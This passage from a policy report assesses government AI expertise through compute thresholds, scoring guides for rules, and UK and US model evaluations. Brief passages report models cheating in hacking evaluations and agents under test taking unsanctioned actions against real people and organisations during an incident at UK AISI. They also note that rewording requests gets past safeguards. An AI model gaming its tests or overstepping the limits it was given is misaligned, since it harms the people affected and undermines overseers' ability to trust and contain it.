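Testing most of a small team also makes it hard to keep results private. If only three people in an agency work on biological risks, publishing their average score reveals a good deal about each of them. The testers could publish results only for the whole agency, or combine results from several years, but either approach would hide which skills are missing.

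Many officials would refuse to take part, and others would give up halfway. In *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) used a survey that guaranteed local officials confidentiality, but 135 of its 690 respondents completed only part of it. More would probably drop out of a test lasting several hours. If 70% of the sample took the test and averaged 60 points, and the other 30% would have averaged 30, the average for the whole sample would be 51. Scores might therefore appear to improve only because more of the weaker officials had refused. Requiring participation would help, but officials might resist a compulsory test that they thought could affect their careers.

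Agencies may also train staff for the test. This is harmless if staff learn to notice selective reporting or leaked test questions, since overseers need those skills, but harmful if they memorise the repeated questions or learn which kinds of flaw the setters tend to plant. Setters can limit the harm by keeping the repeated questions secret and varying the rest, and ministers can help by not tying budgets to the scores.

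Even a perfect test of individuals would not measure what an organisation knows. Ten officials who each find a different flaw can produce an excellent review together if they share their notes. But an engineer may spot a serious flaw that the person making the decision never hears about.

A separate exercise for the whole organisation could test whether the flaws that individual officials notice are reported to the agency's head. With the agency head's agreement, testers would submit a flawed report on an imaginary model through the usual channels and give staff two weeks to respond, using their normal tools and outside contacts. The testers would then compare the flaws that individual officials had noted with those in the final advice to the agency's head.

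## Judging the technical quality of rules and consultations

There are no test results from 2022, but specialists can compare government documents on AI from that year with later ones and judge how much the writers understood. For example, a writer who doesn't know how companies train models may set a limit on computation without explaining which computations an engineer should count, so nobody can measure whether a model exceeds it.

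### A scoring guide

Readers can score each document from 0 to 2 on five questions.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reader apply the definitions? | Not even to clear cases | To clear cases only | Worked examples settle difficult cases too |
| Can someone measure the quantities? | No usable quantity | A measurable quantity but no method | A method and a margin of error |
| Do the writers state known limits? | No | A general warning, or room for exceptions | Specific weaknesses of the chosen measure |
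| Do they respond to technical comments? | No visible response | Changes without reasons | Changes with reasons |
| Do they revise the text when the technology changes? | No plan to revise it | A plan or power to revise it | A revision that names the technical change behind it |

The readers should apply the guide to one question that all the documents address, such as which models a rule covers. Otherwise a 50-page guideline will outscore a two-page order just because it has room for more examples. The readers should also list technical errors separately, since a document can earn all ten points and still contain a false statement about how models work.

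At least three specialists should score every document without discussing it. As with the tests of officials, the scoring should be blind, so an assistant would first remove dates, logos and agency names. This only partly works because the text itself can reveal its age. A mention of ChatGPT, for example, shows that it was written in late 2022 or later. The specialists should therefore also guess when each document appeared. If those who guess a late date score the same text higher than those who guess an early one, their expectations are probably affecting the scores.

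The percentage of scores on which two readers agree is misleading, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Suppose each reader gives 0 in 20% of cases, 1 in 30% and 2 in 50%. Two people scoring at random in those proportions would agree 38% of the time (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

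If the readers agree on 76% of scores, kappa is (0.76 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.61, meaning they achieved 61% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A study with three readers can report kappa for each pair, and should do so for each of the five questions. Readers may agree almost perfectly on whether a text contains a method of measurement but hardly at all on whether its definitions work. In that case the scoring guide needs rewording, and an average over all five questions would hide the problem.

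### Calculating training compute

Several rules for frontier AI use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, to decide which models they cover. For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the model's adjustable numerical settings, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

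The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost four times the threshold of 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act, but 38% of the threshold of 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. To reach the American threshold, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

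A second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. For example, 16,000 chips with a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 70 days, also perform about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An overseer can use one method to check a figure that a company produced with the other.

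The formula can give a badly wrong result for a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Such a model might have a trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them for each token, and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 9 × 10²⁵ operations, far above the EU's threshold. A better estimate of the computation performed counts only the parameters used for each token, which gives 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold.

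### What training compute leaves out

A model can become more useful after training if its developer lets it use more computation per answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 405-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer. If it first reasons through 50,000 tokens, it needs about a hundred times as many. Its training compute stays the same, even if the longer reasoning lets it solve problems it could not solve before.

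EU officials knew about this gap. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), a draft that the AI Office published in April 2025, explicitly left out methods that improve a model while it is running, such as "scaffolding" (software that gives a model tools and breaks its task into steps). This deliberate exclusion shows more understanding than an oversight would, though it leaves the same gap in the rule.

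The AI Act partly makes up for this, because exceeding 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities". The legal test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't meet that test, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. Caputo expected the number to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a small office a clear cut-off. If the office relies on the number, a highly capable model trained with modest compute will come under the stricter rules only if somebody notices it.

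Training compute can also fail to reflect abilities that one model learns from another. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which finalized the April draft, don't require the developer to count the compute used to train the larger model.

The guidelines cover much of the compute used to teach a model to reason. Developers often have a model write many answers and train it further on the best ones. If the resulting data are not public, they have to count the compute for every answer, including the discarded ones. Suppose a developer uses the 405-billion-parameter model to produce 10 trillion tokens and keeps one trillion. Producing them all takes about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which adds 21% to the model's original total, compared with about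 2% if only the kept tokens counted.

### Rules from 2021 to 2025

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those later in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, attributes the addition to the emergence of models such as ChatGPT. Britain's 2022 plan regulated uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Neither document therefore defined which models counted as the most capable, so a reader has no such definition to score. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier large language model, in 2020, so the omission is evidence that officials were not following the frontier closely. The evidence is weak because they may have known about such models and judged that regulating uses would be enough.

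The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) quotes the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from Biden's executive order of October 2023. To qualify, a model must have "at least tens of billions of parameters" and show high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. An engineer can count parameters, but the definition doesn't specify what level of performance counts as high.

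The reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations was easier to apply. Caputo notes that the order also had a threshold for data centres of 10²⁰ operations per second at maximum capacity. A data centre of that size would need about 12 days at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, or a month at 40% of full speed, which is a realistic length for a large training run. Whoever chose the two thresholds therefore probably understood how companies train models.

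The American threshold was ten times the European one, but this doesn't show that either government knew more. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that the order's reporting requirements applied to systems more advanced than any that existed in mid-2024, whereas Caputo notes that GPT-4 and similar models already qualified under the AI Act. The thresholds served different aims, since the Americans wanted early warning of the next generation of models while the Europeans wanted to impose duties on the current one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could see how well the Commerce Department would keep its thresholds up to date.

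The table applies the scoring guide to the parts of five documents that determine which models they cover. The scores illustrate the method, and a panel of blind readers might well change some of them. A dash means that the question doesn't apply or that answering it would require the negotiating records.

| Document | Definitions | Quantities | Limits | Comments | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
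| US executive order, October 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| AI Act, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| NIST misuse guidance, second draft, January 2025 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Commission guidelines, draft, April 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Commission guidelines, final, July 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The Commission's technical guidelines do best on definitions and quantities because they contain worked examples, two methods of calculation and a margin of error. But nobody expects a law or a presidential order to contain sample calculations, so some of the improvement since 2023 reflects the type of document. Comparing two versions of the same text avoids this problem.

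No document scores 2 for revision. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to change its threshold and add other measures as algorithms and hardware improve, but this doesn't guarantee that the Commission will do so. Gardhouse and colleagues identify a problem that a new threshold would not fix. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that its makers and users have clearly separate roles, but AI agents fit neither assumption well.

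### From draft to final text in Brussels

The Commission collected comments on its draft guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and published the final version on 18 July. It had to explain when a model counts as "general-purpose" because the Act refers to models with at least a billion parameters and "a large amount of data" without defining "large". The AI Office proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training had taken more than 10²² operations. It called training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considered benchmarks (standard tests of ability) too immature to replace it.

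Industry groups objected. The BSA (2025), which represents business software companies, warned that a rigid compute threshold could misidentify which companies the law covers. AFME, a European association of financial firms, pointed out that many developers don't disclose how much compute they use. The Commission kept the compute measure but softened it. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, notes that the legal presumption became an "indicative criterion". A model can therefore be classified differently from what its compute suggests if its abilities clearly warrant it.

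A close comparison of the two texts reveals several technical changes.

| April draft | July final | Reason in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²² operations | 10²³ operations | The draft had relied partly on unrepresentative research models |
| Approximations may change the result by up to 5% | Estimates may be up to 30% out | Developers may struggle to get precise figures |
| Presumption covers text and images, but not speech alone | Speech counts as language | Language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason |
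| A model that only writes code is an example of a narrow model | Code counts as text, and the example is gone | None |
| Mixture-of-experts models are an example of combining smaller models | Merging or averaging models' parameters is the example | None |

The AI Office had based its first threshold on only four models with roughly a billion parameters. The European Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the threshold because non-commercial groups had trained some of these models purely for research. The final list drops the two smallest training runs, which used 3 × 10²¹ and 2 × 10²² operations, and adds six others. The final text scores 2 for its response to comments because a reader can check the Commission's reason against the list.

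The new list also shows why the Commission preferred compute to a count of parameters. It includes a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10²³ operations to train because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, about six times as many, falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² operations.

The change to the mixture-of-experts example corrected a mistake. Developers usually train such a model as a single network, and its "experts" are parts of that network rather than separate models joined together. Both versions get full marks for definitions and quantities under the scoring guide, so the scores don't reflect this correction. Readers should therefore list errors separately.

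By widening the margin of error, the Commission made the rule easier to follow but its boundary less sharp. If a company estimates its training compute at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a 5% error could not take the true figure past 10²⁵, but a 30% error could take it to 1.17 × 10²⁵. The trade-off is reasonable because a company has to make its first estimate before training begins.

The final guidelines still contained some errors. They direct readers to paragraph 115 for the definition of "training compute", which is in paragraph 118. One of the eight sample calculations comes to 1.56 × 10²³, which the Commission rounded down to 1.5 × 10²³. Slips like these suggest haste rather than ignorance, and neither changes how the rule applies to any model.

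Published summaries can also miss a change. Under the April draft, a company that modified someone else's model became responsible for it as a new provider if the modification used more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The final limit is a third of the compute used to train the original model, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that raises the limit about four-thousandfold, to 1.3 × 10²⁵. Yet Orrick's comparison describes the threshold as the same in both versions, so anyone scoring a consultation should work from the original texts.

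An agency can also show expertise by rejecting a comment. The AI Office had asked for more examples of models that the presumption should not cover, and AFME proposed regulated uses such as credit assessment. The Commission expanded its list of models outside the rules from four examples to nine, including models that only play chess or predict the weather, but it did not add credit assessment. This distinction makes technical sense because a model that can only predict the weather is narrow, while a general-purpose model that a bank uses for credit checks keeps its other capabilities.

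The guidelines don't show who spotted which problem. Besides the public comments, the Commission had advice from outside experts brought together by its science service, the Joint Research Centre. This group worked with the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025 and produced six reports (Joint Research Centre, 2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) dealt with how to measure compute. Another report, in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed combining results from many benchmarks into a measure of capability. In the final guidelines, the Commission says it may use benchmarks in future.

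### American guidance on misuse and evaluation

In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, released *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the first draft of its voluntary advice on preventing people from using AI models to cause serious harm. More than 70 experts commented. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft, released in January 2025, added appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological risks, and on cyberattacks. It also added advice for developers of open models, which anyone can download, and put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it.

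In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute is unusually frank about what it did not know. It describes a model's size and training compute as useful rules of thumb with "limited precision" and an uncertain relationship to the model's capabilities. It warns that a model may look dangerous in an inexpensive test but not in a realistic one, and that rewording a harmful request is often enough to get past a model's safeguards. Choosing these warnings would require knowing the research fairly well. The draft scores 0 for quantities because it has no usable cut-off for the models it covers, but the Institute had good reason to distrust a cut-off based on size or training compute.

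Matching the changes to the comments is harder. SIIA, a software industry association, had asked CAISI to label practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. In a footnote to the second draft, NIST concedes that companies may be unable to fully achieve some objectives given the current state of the science. That comes close to the request, but a scorer would have to check whether the first draft already contained similar wording. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report incidents after a model's release and for attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several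 changes in line with its own advice. But groups like to claim influence, and several may have made the same suggestion. A table from NIST listing each major comment, with the agency's decision and reason, would show which comments led to changes.

NIST's later guidance deals more with how to test models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft advice for making test results valid and reproducible. Princeton researchers submitted their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) on the last day, drawing on their own work on the reliability of AI agents. In August 2026, NIST opened another draft on evaluation for comment (NIST, 2026).

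The best evidence of expertise in this group is a publication on statistics, NIST AI 800-3. A model's score on 100 questions depends partly on which questions the testers chose. NIST proposed a type of statistical model that accounts for differences between questions, and tried it on results from 22 frontier models and three well-known benchmarks. NIST found that in many cases this method measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods. The analysis is better evidence of expertise than a definition, which officials can copy from another document, because somebody had to do the work and other statisticians can check it.

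NIST's planned guidelines on the security of AI agents could be used for a fairer test of a consultation. NIST had received about 400 submissions on the subject by March 2026 (NIST, 2026). The most common requests included giving each agent its own identity, limiting its access to tools and data, and monitoring it so that people can undo its actions (Technology Policy Institute, 2026). Before the guidelines appear, specialists could mark which requests are technically sound. They could then compare the share of sound requests that NIST accepts with the share of unsound ones. An agency with technical expertise should accept a much larger share of the sound requests, whereas one that goes by popularity will accept the most common requests whether or not they are sound.

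### Who deserves credit for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice details how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, including what they must report. It is hard to use as evidence of officials' expertise because officials did not write it. Independent experts, many of them academics, chaired the drafting and wrote successive versions, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups. They submitted the code to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

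If blind readers gave the Code full marks, the score would show that Brussels could get excellent advice, but not how much of it the AI Office's staff understood. Several people can also contribute to a single change. In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, Bryson (2025) objected to the third draft's assumption that only a few companies would make models with systemic risk. If the chairs had then reworded that passage, Bryson would have supplied the point and the chairs would have judged it correct. An official might have contributed nothing, or might have raised the same problem weeks earlier in a meeting.

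The Commission deserves some credit, since organising the process and choosing capable chairs takes judgement. But outside advice counts as the AI Office's own expertise only if its staff can question that advice. An evaluator could look for signs of this in the drafting records, such as objections from officials that the chairs accepted. The evaluator could also ask staff to explain how the Code's measures should apply to a new kind of model that its writers never considered.

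The AI Office's work with companies would be even better evidence. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Officials themselves have to respond to a developer's engineers in these discussions, which are confidential, so only an auditor with access to the records could score them.

### Vague rules and missing documents

Governments also borrow from each other and from their own earlier documents. The definition in NIST's misuse guidance came from Biden's order, so counting it as evidence of skill in both documents would count the same work twice. A plagiarism check can find copied wording, but copying isn't always a bad sign. An official who picks the best of five available definitions and adapts it correctly shows some understanding. Readers should give credit for the choice and the adaptation, but not for the borrowed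 wording.

Vague wording can be a deliberate choice. Schuett and colleagues compare broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems "safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage companies to meet the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. The researchers recommend starting mainly with principles, supervising companies closely and moving towards rules as knowledge improves, partly because regulators have limited expertise and are better at judging a company's safety practices than at designing them.

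A rule may state only a broad principle because an expert knew the science was unsettled, because an official didn't know what to write, or because politicians couldn't agree on anything more precise. All three would get the same low mark for definitions under the scoring guide. An explanation published with the rule can help distinguish these cases, for instance by listing the measurements that don't yet exist and setting a date to review the rule. Precision can also mislead, because writing a threshold of 10²⁵ operations into a law takes less knowledge than explaining when that threshold will stop being useful.

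Published documents are a selected sample of what officials write. Agencies may abandon their weakest drafts, and political leaders may block some of the best. The sample shrank further when CAISI halted publication in 2026. UK AISI doesn't write binding rules, so a comparison based on regulations would leave out most of its work. An audit office could reduce the selection bias by drawing a random sample of technical advice, published and unpublished, from each year since 2022 and having readers with security clearance assess it.

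## What government testing of AI models shows

A completed test of an AI model is better evidence of technical expertise than a headcount, because running a test takes skill and outsiders can check the result. If the testers publish their tasks, settings and scores, another laboratory can repeat the test and find mistakes. A test demonstrates more skill when the testers did more of the work themselves.

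### How an evaluation works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives enough detail to follow an evaluation from start to finish. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's 21-page report is dated 8 July.

Testers first need access to the model. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights (its parameters), so CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers. The weights of the American models used for comparison are secret, so CAISI had to send questions to those models through cloud services. To test capability, it used versions of the latest American models that are unavailable to the public and have some safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses the task.

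The next step is to choose the tasks. Because questions from public benchmarks may have leaked into models' training data, CAISI added PortBench, a private test it wrote, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. On a public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, 12 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench it scored 42% and was 19 points behind. Leaked questions may explain part of the wider gap, but the tests also measure different skills.

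Testers then have to get the model to perform at its best, which researchers call elicitation. This involves choosing its instructions, its tools and how long it may work. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommended, including a special prompt for mathematics. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check its own setup.

Grading is easy when a task has a definite end. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and it either finds the text or doesn't. Written answers are harder to grade. CAISI used other AI models to judge whether GLM-5.2 had complied with dangerous requests, so somebody had to check those models too. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* work includes a statistical method for checking AI graders, published in July 2025.

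Evaluators then have to interpret the scores, because a model may fail when a question is faulty or succeed by cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. IFP notes that evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to catch such problems.

The last step is to write a report that gives the margin of error and the limits of the test. For example, CAISI warned that anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

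### A ladder of competence

The table ranks what a testing body can do from easiest to hardest, with the clearest public example of each.

| Achievement | Clearest example |
|---|---|
| Repeating a company's test | CAISI matched Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks |
| Running an established test alone | CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench, a university test of hacking ability, and ran it on several models |
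| Designing a new test | UK AISI built a simulated company network for models to attack |
| Finding what the developer missed | British and American testers found unknown weaknesses in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Changing a release decision | No clear example; the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 comes closest |

The evidence that government testers found weaknesses the companies had missed comes from the companies themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described giving their models to both institutes, whose researchers found a range of previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. A company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, which makes the admission more credible. But companies also gain from looking cooperative, and an outsider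 judging their account would need to know how serious the flaws were and how long each company's own team had looked for them.

A government needs legal power or influence, as well as skill, to change a release decision. A minister with the right powers can block a model that no official has tested, so an example belongs at the top of the ladder only if a government test led to the decision.

### British tests

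UK AISI has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023, using increasingly demanding methods. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges and then built "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody in the British government was doing this for frontier models in 2022. The institute has now extended the work for three years, so the ability has lasted beyond any single project.

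Around the end of 2024, the British and American institutes tested a model together before its release, according to NIST. Joint tests show that two bodies can agree on a method and get access in time, but one partner may do most of the work. A scorer should therefore credit each institute only with the parts that evidence shows it built or ran.

Attribution is easier with Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent to test the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect. American government engineers could have written or bought other software, so their choice is a better sign of Inspect's quality than a count of downloads. But because both institutes use Inspect, a fault in it could affect their results in the same way.

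UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tried, but the expert effort needed to get past them differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

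The biology work needed skills beyond software engineering. In one study, people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also had some AI-written protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that its marking scheme separated workable protocols from those that only looked convincing.

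Outsiders can verify only part of this, because UK AISI reported trends without comparing named developers and withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. It also acknowledged that it might generally underestimate what models could do.

Testers limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, partly to save money. UK AISI and the company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual on hacking tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the finding to several other fields.

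The researchers ran the same models with small and large token budgets and measured each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with an 80% success rate. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the hardest tasks first and makes a model look safer than it is. On a medical benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

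Larger token budgets also changed the apparent speed of progress. In February 2026 UK AISI had estimated that time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, about half the doubling time it had estimated the previous November. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper than with 2.5 million. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9, though the two estimates cover somewhat different sets of models.

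This finding is among the best evidence of expertise from any government, because the institute found a flaw in a method that it and most other testers had been using. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) notes that the most informative tests may be expensive. A body with skilled staff but little computing power could therefore publish careful results that understate the risks.

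The institute also had a serious failure that month. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The testers had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. The incident counts against the institute's ability to contain what it tests, although it detected and disclosed the problem, which counts in its favour.

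### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's public work consists mostly of evaluations of models from China, which it can often download and test without the developer's consent.

| Published | Model | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Behind American models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the American frontier |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about 6 months earlier |
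| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (joint test with UK AISI) | Well below the best American models at hacking |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered performance, cost, security and adoption. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*.

The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro did more to correct a developer's account. DeepSeek reported that its model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench and a private set of visual puzzles. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did worst.

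To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and estimates both from the table of successes and failures:

*probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

CAISI then converted ability into a score on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

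The method has weaknesses. It assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model, but DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and trailed it by 16 points on PortBench, a pattern that a single score hides. Mathematics counted for a fifth of the total, but every model got at least 90% on those tests, so they did little to separate the models. CAISI estimated one of DeepSeek's hacking scores from a subset of the tasks, and outsiders can't check PortBench because it is private.

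The token limits are a bigger concern. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens for PortBench and for its hacking challenges, two months after UK AISI had published evidence that modest token limits understate hacking ability. The two institutes count tokens differently, so their limits aren't directly comparable. Giving every model the same limit was fair in one sense, but UK AISI later found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. With a higher limit, the eight-month gap might have been longer or shorter.

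CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. UK AISI independently reached the same conclusion using 70 tasks of its own. UK AISI also put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind at hacking. CAISI put it eight months behind, but that figure covered mathematics, science and programming as well as hacking.

Both institutes can now work fast. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later, before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the test The Last Ones, while the best American models reached 28.5. The faster assessment was less thorough. The institutes ran only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability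 from one benchmark of 41 tasks. They also gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on that benchmark, but CAISI had reported 21.4% the week before, and they did not explain the difference.

### The Mythos episode

Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release, so it let only selected companies and organisations use the model, to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Governments needed to know whether Anthropic was exaggerating, and the episode became an unplanned test of which public bodies could find out.

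| Public body | Access to Mythos Preview | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Early | Published its own results in April and tested a newer version in May |
| CAISI | By early July at the latest | Published scores on nine benchmarks |
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | None for weeks after the announcement | Had to rely on others |
| EU cybersecurity agency (ENISA) | Offered by June | Could support the Commission's staff |

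UK AISI was the best prepared. It had early access and, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, had been running the same hacking tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos directly with older models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level challenges, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts.

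The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended companies. It could not say whether Mythos could break into well-defended ones, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos failed on a second range, a simulated industrial system called Cooling Tower. The testers noted that the failure did not prove that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computer network there. They ended with advice that any organisation could follow, such as installing security updates promptly and keeping logs.

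Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Chance alone could easily produce the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones. The average number of steps completed uses more of the data, and the first version of Mythos averaged 22, against 16 for the next best model.

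The American response was less orderly. IFP describes the White House hastily setting up a task force while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. CISA, which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks later, so its engineers could not use whatever skill they had during that time.

CAISI tested Mythos Preview with some safeguards disabled and published the scores in its July report on GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who noted that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks. CAISI's results support them on capture-the-flag challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error. But Mythos led by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known weakness in web-browser software into a working attack.

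The EU AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. Anthropic had offered ENISA access, and ENISA also supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit. Pisonero Hernández reported that Commissioner Virkkunen told the European Parliament that companies would have to grant access to models "where necessary", but only from August 2026.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut both models off for everyone.

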